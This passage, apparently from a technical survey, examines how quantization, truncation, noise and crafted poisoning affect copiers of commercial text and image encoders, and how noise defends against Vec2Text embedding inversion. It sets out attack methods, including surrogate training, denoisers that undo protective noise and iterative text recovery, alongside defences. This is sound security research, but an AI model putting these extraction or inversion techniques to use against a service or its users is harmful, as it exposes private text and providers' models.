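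Keeping only the sign of each coordinate, which takes one bit, still preserves much of the vector's direction. If the coordinates follow a bell curve around zero, the vector of signs has a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, with the original. That is slightly higher than the 0.75 for rounding the 768-number vector to one decimal, because every coordinate keeps its sign instead of some being rounded to zero.

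Tateno measured the loss for 33 text encoders on 551 search tasks in 43 languages. Mixedbread's *Asymmetric Quantization* gives results for the company's own encoder, which represents a document with hundreds of short vectors instead of one. Both score the ranking of the top ten results from 0 to 100, and the table shows the change from full precision.

| How the search compares vectors | 33 text encoders, average | Multi-vector encoder |
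|---|---|---|
| 8-bit queries and documents | −1.95 | +0.01 |
| 8-bit queries, one-bit documents | not tested | −0.61 |
| One-bit queries and documents | −6.50 | −7.20 |
| 8-bit search, top 100 re-ranked with full vectors | −0.09 | not tested |
| One-bit search, top 100 re-ranked with full vectors | −0.93 | not tested |

An 8-bit rounding error seems too small to cause a two-point loss by itself. The method also stretches each coordinate to fill the same range. If the search then compares the stretched values directly, a coordinate that barely varies counts as much as one that varies a lot, which may explain most of the loss.

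Re-ranking recovers nearly all of the loss, but the customer needs the full vectors to do it. If a provider returned only one-bit codes as a defence, its customers would lose 6.50 points. Mixedbread avoids most of this loss by keeping queries at 8 bits, which adds little storage because nobody has to store the queries. A provider couldn't safely use this arrangement as a defence, because someone copying the encoder could submit every text as a query and collect 8-bit vectors for all of them.

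Some encoders tolerate compression much better than others. Jina AI found that one-bit codes cut the search score of an older English model from 47.13% to 42.05%, while its German counterpart lost only 4% of its score. Providers can train for this tolerance. *Bekko Embedding* (2026), for example, computed part of the training loss on 8-bit and one-bit versions of the vectors. With re-ranking, its models lost almost nothing under either kind of rounding, but the paper couldn't determine whether the special training was responsible.

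The size of the collection also matters, because more documents compete for the top places in a larger one. *HAKARI-Bench* uses collections of roughly 10,000 documents at most. *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* tested six encoders at 2 to 8 bits per coordinate, and all of them kept most of their search quality down to 4 bits. But an encoder trained to tolerate rounding kept 0.8 to 2.7 points more than the four conventional ones with 10,000 documents, and 2.1 to 12.8 points more with 2.68 million. Commercial customers with large collections may therefore lose more than the averages Tateno reports, unless their provider has trained its encoder to tolerate rounding.

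Providers also sell shorter embeddings. They train the encoder so that the first 256 numbers, say, work as an embedding on their own, a method named Matryoshka after the Russian dolls. This differs from top-k truncation, which keeps different coordinates for each input and which the encoder never learned to expect. Ponel, Polignano and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization*, tested such encoders on 38 text tasks. For one with 1,024 numbers, they found the following shares of its full-length performance:

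| Numbers kept | All tasks | Search only |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 97% | 92% |
| 64 | 89% | 67% |
| 8 | 61% | 6% |

Keeping an eighth of the numbers in each vector, at 8 bits each, retained 94.4% of overall performance in a thirty-second of the space. However, search performance fell far more than performance at sorting or grouping texts, and the three search collections in the test were small.

One-bit codes look much worse in this study than in Tateno's, with search keeping only 49% of its performance at full length. But Ponel and colleagues packed the bits into groups of eight and compared each group as an ordinary number, so the first bit in a group counted 128 times as much as the last. One-bit search tools normally count the bits that differ, so the loss is probably smaller in normal use.

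The most extreme commercial example combines truncation and rounding. MongoDB's *voyage-code-3* (2024) compares Voyage's code-search model with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large on 32 datasets. The Voyage model scored 4.81% higher with 256 one-bit numbers per document (32 bytes) than the OpenAI model did with 3,072 full-precision numbers (12,288 bytes). This is a company's test of its own product against an older competitor, and the Voyage model's lead was larger at full precision. MongoDB also acknowledges that compression "inevitably" lowers quality, but vectors 384 times smaller than OpenAI's were still good enough to sell.

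### Learning from signs alone

None of these search results measures copying, so any conclusion about it is an inference. An 8-bit embedding points in almost the same direction as the original. Rounding to two decimals made no clear difference to Liu and colleagues' copies, and 8-bit rounding errors are far smaller. A copier who buys 8-bit embeddings should therefore get about as good a copy as one who buys full precision. One-bit codes are a harder case because they discard the size of each coordinate.

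A one-bit embedding with 1,024 coordinates is in effect the output of 1,024 two-class classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues showed that a two-class classifier can be copied from its labels, though this took them about 20 times as many queries as copying it from scores. Someone copying an encoder would get all 1,024 labels from each query. But Tramèr and colleagues saved queries by choosing inputs close to a boundary, and no single text lies close to all 1,024 boundaries.

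A textbook model gives a rough estimate of how many extra queries the copier needs when it sees only signs. Suppose the surrogate's features predict part of a coordinate, and the rest is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\tau$. When the predictable part is close to zero, the sign carries $2/\pi$, or about 64%, as much information about the surrogate's weights as the exact value, so the copier would need about 1.6 times as many queries. When the predictable part is $2\tau$ away from zero, the sign is easy to guess and carries only about 13% as much information, so the copier would need nearly eight times as many. Learning from signs would therefore take few extra queries at first and more as the surrogate improves. This model is linear, and deep networks may behave differently.

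Keeping only the signs also removes information about how much each coordinate matters. A coordinate that varies between −0.1 and 0.1 looks the same as one that varies between −0.001 and 0.001. A classifier trained on the copy's vectors could learn suitable weights for each coordinate, but a search tool that compares those vectors directly could not. A copy that got every sign right could still produce the same one-bit codes as the service, so its owner could run the same one-bit search without paying the service.

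The closest experiments are on deep hashing, in which a network turns each image into a short string of bits so that a search engine can find similar images quickly. In *Clean Image May be Dangerous* (2025), an attacker queries a hashing model and trains a local surrogate to imitate its search behaviour. The attacker then uses the surrogate to design images that make the hashing model return malicious results once they are added to its data. The attack succeeded over 70% of the time, even when the surrogate was trained on only a small part of the dataset.

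This shows that an attacker can learn something useful about a model from binary codes. But the success rate measures how well the poisoning worked, so the surrogate may still be a poor replacement for the original. In the main experiments, the attacker knew how the hashing model was built, although the attack also worked without this knowledge. *Model Inversion Attack Against Deep Hashing* (2025) deals with a different risk, that someone could use a hashing model's codes to reconstruct images like those in its training data.

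No one seems to have published an experiment that copies a general-purpose encoder from one-bit embeddings and compares the copy with the service, so the query counts above are estimates. This uncertainty doesn't help a provider that also sells 8-bit embeddings, because the copier can buy those instead.

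## Can a crafted perturbation hurt the copier and spare the customer?

A crafted perturbation can sometimes hurt the copier and spare the customer, at least if the copier doesn't expect it. Random noise, rounding and truncation aren't tailored to how a copier trains, but a provider who poisons its replies designs each perturbation to disrupt that training. Poisoning has worked well for classifier services against unprepared copiers. In the main published test on encoders, it usually spoiled the service along with the copy, but for one of the three encoders it lowered copy accuracy by eight points without visibly harming customers. Copiers who prepared for poisoning have undone nearly all of its effect on some classifiers. Nobody seems to have tested a prepared copier against a poisoned encoder.

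### Turning the copier's gradient

Each small step in training a network uses a gradient, which shows how to change the parameters to reduce the loss fastest. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019), by the same researchers as *Knockoff Nets*, proposed that a classifier service choose its scores so that the copier's training steps go in the wrong direction.

Suppose the service returns scores $y_1, \dots, y_K$ for $K$ classes, and the copier trains a network $F$ to reproduce them with cross-entropy, the usual loss for scores. The next step goes in the direction

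$$g = \sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \, \nabla_w \log F_k(x)$$

where $w$ stands for the network's parameters and $F_k(x)$ is the score it gives to class $k$. Each class has its own direction, along which the network becomes more confident of that class, and the returned scores set the mixture. If the provider returns altered scores $\tilde{y}$, the copier takes a different step $\tilde{g}$. The provider looks for scores that make the angle between $g$ and $\tilde{g}$ as large as possible while the total change, $\sum_k |\tilde{y}_k - y_k|$, stays within a limit $\varepsilon$. It can also require the winning class to stay the same.

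The provider can find such scores with a short search. For each class, it calculates how far the step would turn if that class had the entire score. It then picks the class that turns the step furthest and moves the real scores part of the way towards it. For example, a photograph might score 0.90 for truck, 0.07 for bus, zero for frog and 0.03 for everything else. If the search picks frog and $\varepsilon$ is 0.6, the service returns 0.63 for truck, 0.05 for bus and 0.30 for frog. A customer who reads only the winning class still sees "truck", but the copier trains a network to give the photograph a score of 0.30 for frog.

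The provider can't see the copier's network, so it computes the directions on a stand-in network. One with random weights worked best, perhaps because a network that makes large errors gives clearer gradients. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) later replaced the search with an algorithm that provably finds the best scores for a closely related goal.

Orekondy and colleagues allowed the copier 50,000 queries. For a classifier of handwritten digits, poisoning lowered the copy's accuracy from 99.1% to 69.8% and the service's own accuracy by less than one point. For a classifier of birds, it lowered the copy's accuracy from 65.1% to 41.9% and the service's by two points. Moving the scores towards a random class worked poorly, so the gradient calculation was justified.

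The perturbations didn't turn the copier's training steps very far, though. In a test on CIFAR10, the provider computed them with exact knowledge of the copier's network. At settings that kept the service usable, the average turn was 24.9°. A step turned by that angle still makes about 91% as much progress in the right direction, so the copier mostly just learns more slowly. The average turn passed 90°, where a step makes the copy worse, only at the largest possible distortion.

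For the bird classifier, returning only the label lowered the copy's accuracy by about 23 points, as much as poisoning did, and changed no labels. Poisoning's one advantage there was that customers still got scores, although distorted ones.

### Four gradients for an encoder

Dziedzic and colleagues worked out what the same defence would require for an encoder. A classifier provider has to consider only the copier's training run, because its customers read the scores and don't train on them. Customers of an encoder service do train on the replies, so the provider has to consider two learners and compare four gradients.

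| Who is training | With the clean vector | With the perturbed vector | What the provider wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier, training a surrogate encoder | $a$ | $b$ | $a$ and $b$ to differ |
| Customer, training a classifier | $c$ | $d$ | $c$ and $d$ to agree |

If the copier uses squared error, the formulas on the copier's side are simple. Let $y$ be the clean vector with $n$ coordinates, $\delta$ the perturbation, $F(x)$ the surrogate's current output, and $J$ the matrix that shows how each output responds to each parameter. Then

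$$a = \frac{2}{n} J^{T}(y - F(x)), \qquad b = a + \frac{2}{n} J^{T}\delta$$

The effect of a perturbation $\delta$ depends on its size relative to $y - F(x)$, the surrogate's current error. Early in training that error is large, so a small $\delta$ barely changes the direction of the training step, but as the error shrinks, the same $\delta$ can outweigh it. A small perturbation would therefore let the copier learn the rough shape of the encoder and interfere mainly with the finer detail.

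To compute $a$ and $b$, the provider needs a surrogate for the copier's encoder. To compute $c$ and $d$, it also needs a simulated customer, which is much harder to supply because the customer's gradient depends on the classifier and on the correct label for each image, and the provider has neither. One customer may label a photograph "truck", another "red" and a third "illegally parked". Dziedzic and colleagues suggest that the provider could consider several possible tasks or make customers choose a task in advance. Each additional customer adds a constraint on the perturbation.

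A perturbation $\delta$ changes the gap between the scores of two of a customer's classes by $(w_1 - w_2) \cdot \delta$, which is zero if $\delta$ is at right angles to the difference between the two weight vectors. A linear classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign has at most 42 independent differences. If the embedding has 512 coordinates, at least 470 independent directions remain in which the provider can move the vector without changing any of that customer's results. But thirteen customers with unrelated tasks of this size could use up all 512, leaving the provider no direction that meets this condition for every customer.

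Even with a single customer, this trick would let the copier receive the 42 useful directions undisturbed and learn them as well as before. The copy would be worse at other tasks, but probably not at reading traffic signs, the only job that somebody is known to pay for.

Dziedzic and colleagues call the two-sided calculation complicated and expensive. They didn't run it, and no one else seems to have done so.

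### What a classifier provider can promise

Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, write down exactly what a perturbed reply must preserve for the customers of a classifier. With $y$ for the true scores and $\hat{y}$ for the returned ones, the conditions are

$$\sum_k |\hat{y}_k - y_k| \le \varepsilon, \qquad \arg\max_k \hat{y}_k = \arg\max_k y_k, \qquad \hat{y}_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k \hat{y}_k = 1$$

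The perturbation can change the scores only by a limited amount, must keep the winning class the same, and must leave the scores as valid probabilities. Keeping the winning class the same matters most because it protects every customer's labels.

The distance limit is a less exact safeguard. Some customers use the scores themselves, in different ways, and Tang and colleagues chose the total change in the scores as a general proxy for the effect on all these uses. They tested one use, in which a customer treats a low top score as a sign that an image is unlike anything in the training data. They measured how often a familiar image gets a higher top score than an unfamiliar one, where guessing gives 50%. With their defence and a distance limit of up to 0.75 (the maximum possible is 2), the figure stayed at 80% or more. Returning only the label reduced it to 50%.

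Only the distance limit applies to an encoder, because an embedding has no top class and its coordinates don't have to add up to a fixed total. Tang and colleagues tested only image classifiers. They expect their method could work for other kinds of model if someone rewrites the constraints and the loss, but they leave this to future work.

*JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes *ModelGuard* as a blueprint for language-model services that also return scores or embeddings. The provider could clip these, round them at random or add calibrated noise, and leave the main text reply unchanged. This is reasonable advice when customers mainly want the text, but it doesn't help an encoder service, whose main reply is the embedding.

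### A test on three encoders

Liu and colleagues tested poisoning on the same three small encoders, with the same traffic-sign task, that they had used for rounding and truncation. Write $T(x)$ for the service's true vector and $S'(x)$ for the output of a simulated surrogate that the provider has trained. For each query, the provider chooses the perturbation $\delta$ that maximises

$$d\big(T(x)+\delta,\; S'(x)\big) + \lambda \, d\big(T(x)+\delta,\; S'(\mathcal{A}(x))\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

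Here $d$ is the distance between two vectors, $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is an altered version of the image, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. This is the copier's loss, which the provider tries to maximize.

Liu and colleagues' test favoured the provider by assuming that it knew the copier's training settings, including the distance measure, the weight $\lambda$ and the ways of altering images. A real provider would have to guess most of these settings. In the test, the provider used them to train its simulated surrogate on the encoder's own training images.

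Without the second term, the provider can easily find the best perturbation by pushing the vector away from the simulated copy's output. If the service's vector is (0.2, −0.5) and the simulated copy gives (0.1, −0.1), the difference is (0.1, −0.4). With a limit of 0.1 on the length of the perturbation, the provider moves the vector 0.1 in that direction and returns about (0.22, −0.60). With a limit of 0.1 on each coordinate, it moves each by the full 0.1 and returns (0.3, −0.6).

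This differs somewhat from the defence that Orekondy and colleagues designed, which turns the copier's gradient. Here the false target lies beyond the true one on the same line, so if the copier's network were identical to the simulated one, its next step on that image would point in the same direction as before but overshoot. The gradient-turning version is still untested for encoders.

The table shows the accuracy of a customer's classifier and of one built on the copy. Liu and colleagues first limited the length of the perturbation, then the change to each coordinate.

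| Limit | CIFAR10 customer | CIFAR10 copy | Food101 customer | Food101 copy | STL10 customer | STL10 copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 80.67% | 79.43% | 79.69% | 78.12% | 74.97% | 74.57% |
| Length 1 | 80.73% | 74.14% | 78.13% | 75.07% | 73.37% | 75.19% |
| Length 3 | 82.43% | 71.12% | 74.11% | 72.79% | 73.59% | 73.70% |
| Length 5 | 80.44% | 72.85% | 73.49% | 71.70% | 67.51% | 71.19% |
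| Length 7 | 75.81% | 68.38% | 63.32% | 61.50% | 60.84% | 60.83% |
| Length 10 | 66.91% | 57.56% | 48.14% | 51.68% | 48.28% | 53.41% |
| 0.01 per coordinate | 79.29% | 77.96% | 76.87% | 75.52% | 71.01% | 74.67% |
| 0.03 per coordinate | 74.18% | 71.25% | 69.59% | 69.93% | 64.60% | 65.59% |
| 0.05 per coordinate | 70.75% | 56.52% | 64.43% | 58.24% | 60.26% | 56.73% |
| 0.07 per coordinate | 65.61% | 50.13% | 58.04% | 50.24% | 55.45% | 48.30% |
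| 0.1 per coordinate | 56.92% | 40.27% | 49.49% | 42.07% | 49.60% | 42.65% |

In the bottom row for Food101, which is typical of the strong settings, the copy's accuracy fell from 78.12% to 42.07%, while customers' accuracy fell from 79.69% to 49.49%. With the STL10 encoder and a limit on length, the copy was about as good as the service or better at every setting. Liu and colleagues conclude that poisoning degrades the copy by degrading the service.

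*BESA*, the work on removing perturbations, cites the drop in the copy's accuracy from 78.12% to 42.07% as evidence that these defences can be effective, but leaves out the 30 points that customers lost in the same row. Anyone who reads only that citation would think that poisoning did not hurt customers.

Poisoning at 0.05 per coordinate and above left all three copies less accurate than the service, which rounding rarely did. The gap was 4 to 17 points. But customers lost 10 to 30 points at these settings, so the settings are of no use to a provider.

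### The CIFAR10 exception

The CIFAR10 encoder behaved differently when the limit was on the perturbation's length. At length 3, copy accuracy fell from 79.43% to 71.12%, while customer accuracy rose from 80.67% to 82.43%. The defence removed the whole benefit of copying, since the copier could reach 71.40% without the service.

The rows on either side of length 3 show the same pattern, which makes it less likely that the result is one lucky row in a table of this size. At length 1 the copy lost 5.3 points and customers lost none, and at length 5 the copy lost 6.6 points and customers lost 0.2. Repeated training runs in this study seem to differ by about two points, so the customers' gain at length 3 is probably due to chance, but the copy's loss is too large and consistent to dismiss.

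Here a perturbation hurt the copier and spared the customer for one encoder, one task and one kind of copier, so we can't rule this out in general. Liu and colleagues don't discuss the exception, and their summary of the results is too pessimistic for this encoder.

The exception doesn't contradict the argument about perfect copies. A surrogate that reproduced the poisoned vectors exactly would have scored 82.43%, the same as the service. The actual surrogate scored 11 points lower because it failed to learn those vectors from a few thousand photographs. A copier with more queries might learn them, but the poisoning test didn't vary the number of queries.

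There is a plausible reason why this poisoning could spare customers. Let $r = T(x) - S'(x)$ be the part of the true vector that the simulated copy got wrong. With a limit on length, and again leaving out the term for altered images, the service returns

$$S'(x) + \left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert r\rVert}\right) r$$

The perturbation enlarges $r$, the part of the vector that is hard to copy. A real copier with similar settings will probably have trouble with that part too, and errors there now matter more. The customer doesn't have to predict $r$ from the image, because the service computes it, and enlarging $r$ doesn't destroy the information in it. This explanation is untested and doesn't account for the other two encoders. Perhaps their vectors are shorter, which would make a perturbation of length 3 relatively larger.

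It does fit another odd result. Moving each of 512 coordinates by at most 0.1 gives a perturbation of length at most $0.1\sqrt{512}$, or about 2.3. The CIFAR10 encoder's customers lost 24 points to this perturbation but none to the longer one, of length 3. A per-coordinate limit makes the provider move every coordinate by the same amount, even those that the simulated copy had almost right, and this distorts $r$ instead of just enlarging it. Distance is evidently a poor measure of what customers lose, and it is the only part of *ModelGuard*'s conditions that an encoder provider can use.

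*Model Privacy* (2025) gives some theoretical support to the idea that a provider can defend itself against a copier whose learning method is known, such as polynomial regression or averaging the replies to the $k$ most similar queries. It allows the perturbations to depend on one another in any way, and finds that such a defence can keep the quality of the service high.

Coordinated errors hurt a copier that averages over neighbours more than independent errors of the same size do. Suppose the copier averages 100 replies, each with an error of 0.1. Independent errors mostly cancel, leaving the average off by about 0.01, but if the provider makes all 100 point the same way, the average is off by the full 0.1. A coordinated perturbation can therefore be a tenth as large as random noise and do the same harm to this copier, while each customer sees only the smaller error. But the provider has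 to know which replies the copier will average. The favourable result for CIFAR10 also came from a test in which the provider knew how the copier trained.

### Copiers who expect the defence

A copier who knows about a defence can change methods. For example, a constant offset of 10 hurt the copier in Dziedzic and colleagues' noise experiment, but it would not affect a copier who subtracts the average vector.

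Orekondy and colleagues tested several ways around their own defence, including other network designs, other training software and repeated queries. The copier's best response was to discard the scores and train on the winning class alone. On CIFAR10, this recovered essentially all of the copy's original accuracy when the provider kept the winning class fixed, but left it nine points short when the provider allowed the winning class to change. The lasting protection therefore seems to have come from wrong labels, which customers also received.

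Tang and colleagues tried stronger copiers, who estimate the true scores from the returned ones before training. The table shows copy accuracy for two classifiers, one for everyday objects and one for birds. All these defences leave the winning class unchanged. The "prepared" columns give the best result of any attack tested.

| Defence | Objects, unprepared | Objects, prepared | Birds, unprepared | Birds, prepared |
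|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.00% | 83.00% | 71.28% | 71.28% |
| Prediction poisoning | 66.20% | 82.80% | 49.90% | 71.16% |
| Rounding to one decimal | 79.53% | 81.76% | 63.27% | 66.33% |
| *ModelGuard*, shared replies | 71.72% | 75.17% | 52.97% | 55.56% |
| Label only | 72.47% | 75.81% | 49.10% | 53.33% |

Prediction poisoning had the second-best result on birds and the best on objects against unprepared copiers, but it was nearly worthless against prepared ones. The altered scores still contained almost all the information in the true scores, so someone who knew how the provider altered them could work backwards to the true scores.

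The two defences that held up destroy information. Label-only output discards the scores. The stronger version of *ModelGuard* keeps a store of score lists and checks it for each query. If the store holds a list with the same winning class within the distance limit, the service returns that list, always choosing the oldest match so that repeating a query reveals nothing new. Otherwise it returns the true scores and adds them to the store. Many different images get the same reply, so the copier cannot calculate the true scores from it.

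Tang and colleagues prove a limit on how well anyone can undo this. For $N$ replies with $C$ scores each, any estimate $\tilde{Y}$ of the true scores $Y$ has an expected squared error of at least

$$\frac{NC}{2\pi e}\exp\!\left(\frac{2}{NC}\,h(Y \mid \hat{Y})\right)$$

where $h(Y \mid \hat{Y})$ measures the uncertainty about the true scores that remains after seeing the returned ones, $\hat{Y}$. The provider's aim is to keep this uncertainty as high as the conditions for customers allow.

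The limit also applies to customers, since they see the same replies. Customers of a classifier can accept this because they still get the label. An encoder service that reused old vectors in this way would give two similar photographs the same embedding, so customers could not tell them apart when classifying them or ranking them in a search.

Even for classifiers, the protection depends on the task. On CIFAR10, which has ten classes, the best copy reached 87.86% without a defence, 86.16% from labels alone and 85.36% against the stronger version of *ModelGuard*. Ten labels are apparently so easy to learn that the scores add little.

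### Removing a perturbation from an embedding

*BESA* applies the idea of a prepared copier to encoders. The copier's software detects which kind of perturbation the service is using and applies a learned correction to the vectors before the surrogate trains on them. The study added this method to three existing attacks and tested them against top-k truncation, rounding, Gaussian noise and pairs of these.

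The largest gain came on handwritten digits, where the service combined rounding with noise and the correction raised copy accuracy by 24.63 points, from 71.24% to 95.87%. The software identified the defence in over 98% of cases on the two easiest image collections and slightly less often on harder ones. Truncation is easy to recognise from its zeros, and rounding is easy to recognise from the number of digits.

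The study also tested the correction against a kind of perturbation left out of its training. The gains in these tests ranged from about 3 to 18 points and were typically 7 to 8. The correction seems to help against defences it wasn't trained on, though usually by much less than the headline figure.

*BESA* gives neither customers' accuracy nor an undefended baseline for any of the defences, so it is hard to judge how much of this comes from removing a perturbation. A defence that the correction defeats may already have reduced customers' accuracy too much for any provider to use.

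The results for plain rounding show why the missing baseline matters. When *BESA* ran the attack of Liu and colleagues on handwritten digits against rounding alone, the copy reached 85.46%, and the correction raised this to 97.68%. In the original study, rounding lowered the copies' accuracy by at most 2.4 points on traffic signs, and copies of three undefended encoders scored between 96.56% and 98.70% on handwritten digits. The comparison is loose because the encoders and tasks differ. Still, a drop of about 12 points from rounding would be surprising unless the rounding was very coarse, and *BESA* doesn't say how many digits it kept.

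The low starting figures could instead come from how the surrogates were trained. If so, the correction may be improving the copies in general, perhaps by transferring information from the other encoders used to build it, and might produce a similar gain with no defence in place. Running the correction on clean vectors would have shown whether it does.

Some of the figures are also inconsistent. One of the three existing attacks, run without the correction, scored 79.65% on handwritten digits under top-k truncation in the main results but 57.43% in the tests with unfamiliar defences. The two scores should be about the same, since neither involved the correction, and the unexplained 22-point difference is nearly as large as the headline gain. In the tests with unfamiliar noise, three of the six accuracies for house numbers reappear to the last decimal in the results for a different image collection,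 which looks like a copying error.

The study also did not test the defence that worked on the CIFAR10 encoder. Its "noise poisoning" is ordinary Gaussian noise, which does not depend on how the copier trains. A crafted perturbation might be harder to remove, because it depends on a simulated copy that only the provider has, or easier, because it follows a fixed rule with no randomness. The eleven-point gap between customer and copy on CIFAR10 is the best result any poisoned encoder has achieved, but the copier in that test trained on the vectors as they arrived.

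## Why can noise hide a text from its embedding but not hide the encoder?

Researchers also recommend adding noise to embeddings to prevent embedding inversion, in which someone who has obtained a vector works out the text behind it. Noise works better against inversion than against copying the encoder because the attacker, like the customer, has only one noisy vector for each text and nothing to average it with.

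### Getting the text back

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed that a program can often recover a text from its embedding. Many companies store embeddings of their documents in a database that another company runs, assuming that nobody can read them. The paper's program, Vec2Text, trains on 5 million passages paired with their embeddings. To recover a new text, it guesses the text, sends the guess to the encoder, compares the resulting vector with the original vector, and repeatedly corrects the guess in this way. In one example, the first guess gave a German painter the wrong birth date and birthplace, and the fourth matched the original text exactly. At its most thorough setting, Vec2Text exactly recovered 92% of 32-token passages from the vectors of GTR-base, a public text encoder.

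Text can also be recovered from the embeddings of commercial encoders. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained Vec2Text on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. With at most five rounds of correction, it recovered 47.4% of short health-related prompts exactly, ignoring capitalization. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* reports recovering 36% of easy passwords from the vectors of an older OpenAI encoder.

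### Vec2Text against noise

Morris and colleagues added Gaussian noise with mean zero to GTR-base's vectors, then ran Vec2Text for ten rounds to try to recover the text. They scored the recovered text with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share on a scale from 0 to 100. They also measured the quality of the top ten search results, averaged over a range of collections and shown here on the same 0 to 100 scale.

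| Standard deviation of the noise | Text recovered (BLEU) | Search quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.4 | 30.2 |
| 0.001 | 72.3 | 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 10.3 | 29.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At a noise level of 0.01, BLEU fell by 87% and search quality by 2%. No experiment using random noise to prevent copying of the encoder has come close to this trade-off. However, the loss in search quality varied and was 6% on one news collection. Search quality was also low even without noise, because the test cut every text to 32 tokens.

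The paper mistakenly says that search quality holds up at a noise level of 0.1, but its own table shows this for 0.001. Search stops working at 0.1, so anyone who followed the text could break their search.

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* confirms the trend on five search collections, again with the best result at a noise level of 0.01. It also reports that 8-bit rounding lowered BLEU from 59.1 to 19.0 on one collection and from 35.9 to 27.3 on another, while search quality hardly changed. These drops are surprisingly large, because the 8-bit rounding error on a vector of length one can't have a standard deviation above about 0.0023 and would usually be far smaller. Random noise of 0.001 lowered Vec2Text's BLEU by only a tenth. Something else in the set-up may have contributed to the drops from rounding.

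### Why search survives

A search tool typically scores a document by the dot product of its vector with the query's vector. Suppose both have length one and 768 coordinates, and the provider adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each coordinate of both. Write $q$ and $v$ for the clean vectors and $\eta$ and $\delta$ for their noise. The score changes by

$$q\cdot\delta + v\cdot\eta + \eta\cdot\delta$$

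The first two terms each have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, regardless of the number of coordinates, because only the noise along the other vector affects the score. The last term has a standard deviation of $\sigma^2\sqrt{768}$. At $\sigma = 0.01$, the score moves by about 0.014, although the noise added to each vector has a length of about 0.28. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the score moves by about 0.31, which is enough to rank thousands of wrong documents above the right one.

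Vec2Text uses all 768 coordinates. It corrects each guess using the difference between the target vector and the guess's vector, which shrinks as the guess improves. In the painter example, the second guess had the wrong day and a misspelt birthplace, yet its vector had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the target. Since both vectors have length one, they were only 0.14 apart. Noise of length 0.28 is twice as large as that difference and hides it.

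### Attackers who expect noise

Vec2Text was trained only on clean vectors, and Morris and colleagues warned that training on noisy ones might help. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried this with noise of 0.01 on two public encoders, GTR-base and GTE-base.

| Attack | GTR-base, BLEU | GTE-base, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 62.5 | 43.9 |
| Noise, trained on clean vectors | 13.5 | 8.5 |
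| Noise, trained on noisy vectors | 19.2 | 12.5 |
| Noise, with a separate denoiser | 36.2 | 26.9 |
| Noise, denoiser and inverter trained together | 48.8 | 31.5 |

Training on noisy vectors helped only a little, but a denoiser recovered most of the lost text. The full attack reached 78% of the noise-free score on GTR-base and 72% on GTE-base.

The denoiser, a function $h$, takes a noisy vector $y$ and estimates the clean vector $z$. The attacker never sees $z$, so the usual squared error isn't available. For Gaussian noise on $d$ coordinates, a formula from the statistician Charles Stein gives the average error without it:

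$$E\lVert h(y)-z\rVert^2 = E\left[\lVert h(y)-y\rVert^2 + 2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{div}\,h(y)\right] - d\sigma^2$$

Here $\mathrm{div}\,h$ is the sum of how much each output coordinate changes with the matching input coordinate. A denoiser that returns $y$ unchanged has a first term of zero and a divergence of $d$, so its error is $d\sigma^2$, the total variance of the noise. To do better, $h$ has to ignore changes in $y$ that look like noise while keeping its output close to $y$.

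On GTR-base, the first version of the denoiser removed only 29% of the squared error, but this nearly doubled BLEU. The attack could probably be made stronger. Wang, Cui and colleagues assume the attacker has no clean vectors, but they acknowledge that an attacker can choose texts, query each one repeatedly and average the results. These averages could serve as clean examples for training an ordinary denoiser.

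Some attackers can query the clean encoder, for instance when a company buys ordinary embeddings and adds its own noise before storing them. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) assumes this access. In its attack, a language model proposes words, and the attacker keeps the texts whose vectors come closest to the target. The paper reports that the attack stays effective with noise of up to 0.01, though it recovers the gist more than the wording. In the noisy-only test by Wang, Cui and colleagues, the same attack scored a BLEU of just 1.3 on GTR-base.

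Other defences choose the perturbation more carefully. *TextCrafter* (Tang, Jiang and Niu, 2025) trains a network to pick its direction. The reward is higher if the vector stays near the original and near the centre of a group of other embeddings, and if a classifier finds fewer signs of personal information in it. The table gives customers' accuracy on four text-sorting tasks, at settings that held Vec2Text's BLEU below 3.

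| Task | No protection | Gaussian noise of 0.1 | TextCrafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news (Financial PhraseBank) | 95.5% | 65% | 76% |
| Drug side effects (ADE) | 98% | 63% | 75% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 98.5% | 73% | 79% |
| News topics (AG News) | 86% | 63.5% | 74.5% |

TextCrafter beats Gaussian noise by 6 to 12 points, but its customers still lose 11.5 to 23 points. The comparison also uses Gaussian noise ten times as strong as the level Morris and colleagues found best. Tang, Jiang and Niu didn't retrain Vec2Text on the protected vectors, so their result has the same weakness as the original noise test.

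### A limit for one text, but not for an encoder

Information theory puts a ceiling on what anyone can learn from one noisy vector. If a vector has $d$ coordinates and a length of one, and the noise is Gaussian, a single reply can carry at most

$$\frac{d}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1}{d\sigma^2}\right) \text{ bits}$$

With 768 coordinates, the capacity is about 1,460 bits at $\sigma = 0.01$ and 68 bits at $\sigma = 0.1$. Real embeddings aren't spread evenly in all directions, so their true capacity is lower. A passage of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes at most 480 bits. Noise of 0.01 therefore leaves enough capacity in principle for three such passages, which fits the success of the newer attacks. Noise of 0.1 would make it impossible to recover most passages of that length exactly, but it also ruins search. A useful level may exist between the two, but Morris and colleagues didn't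 test any levels in that range.

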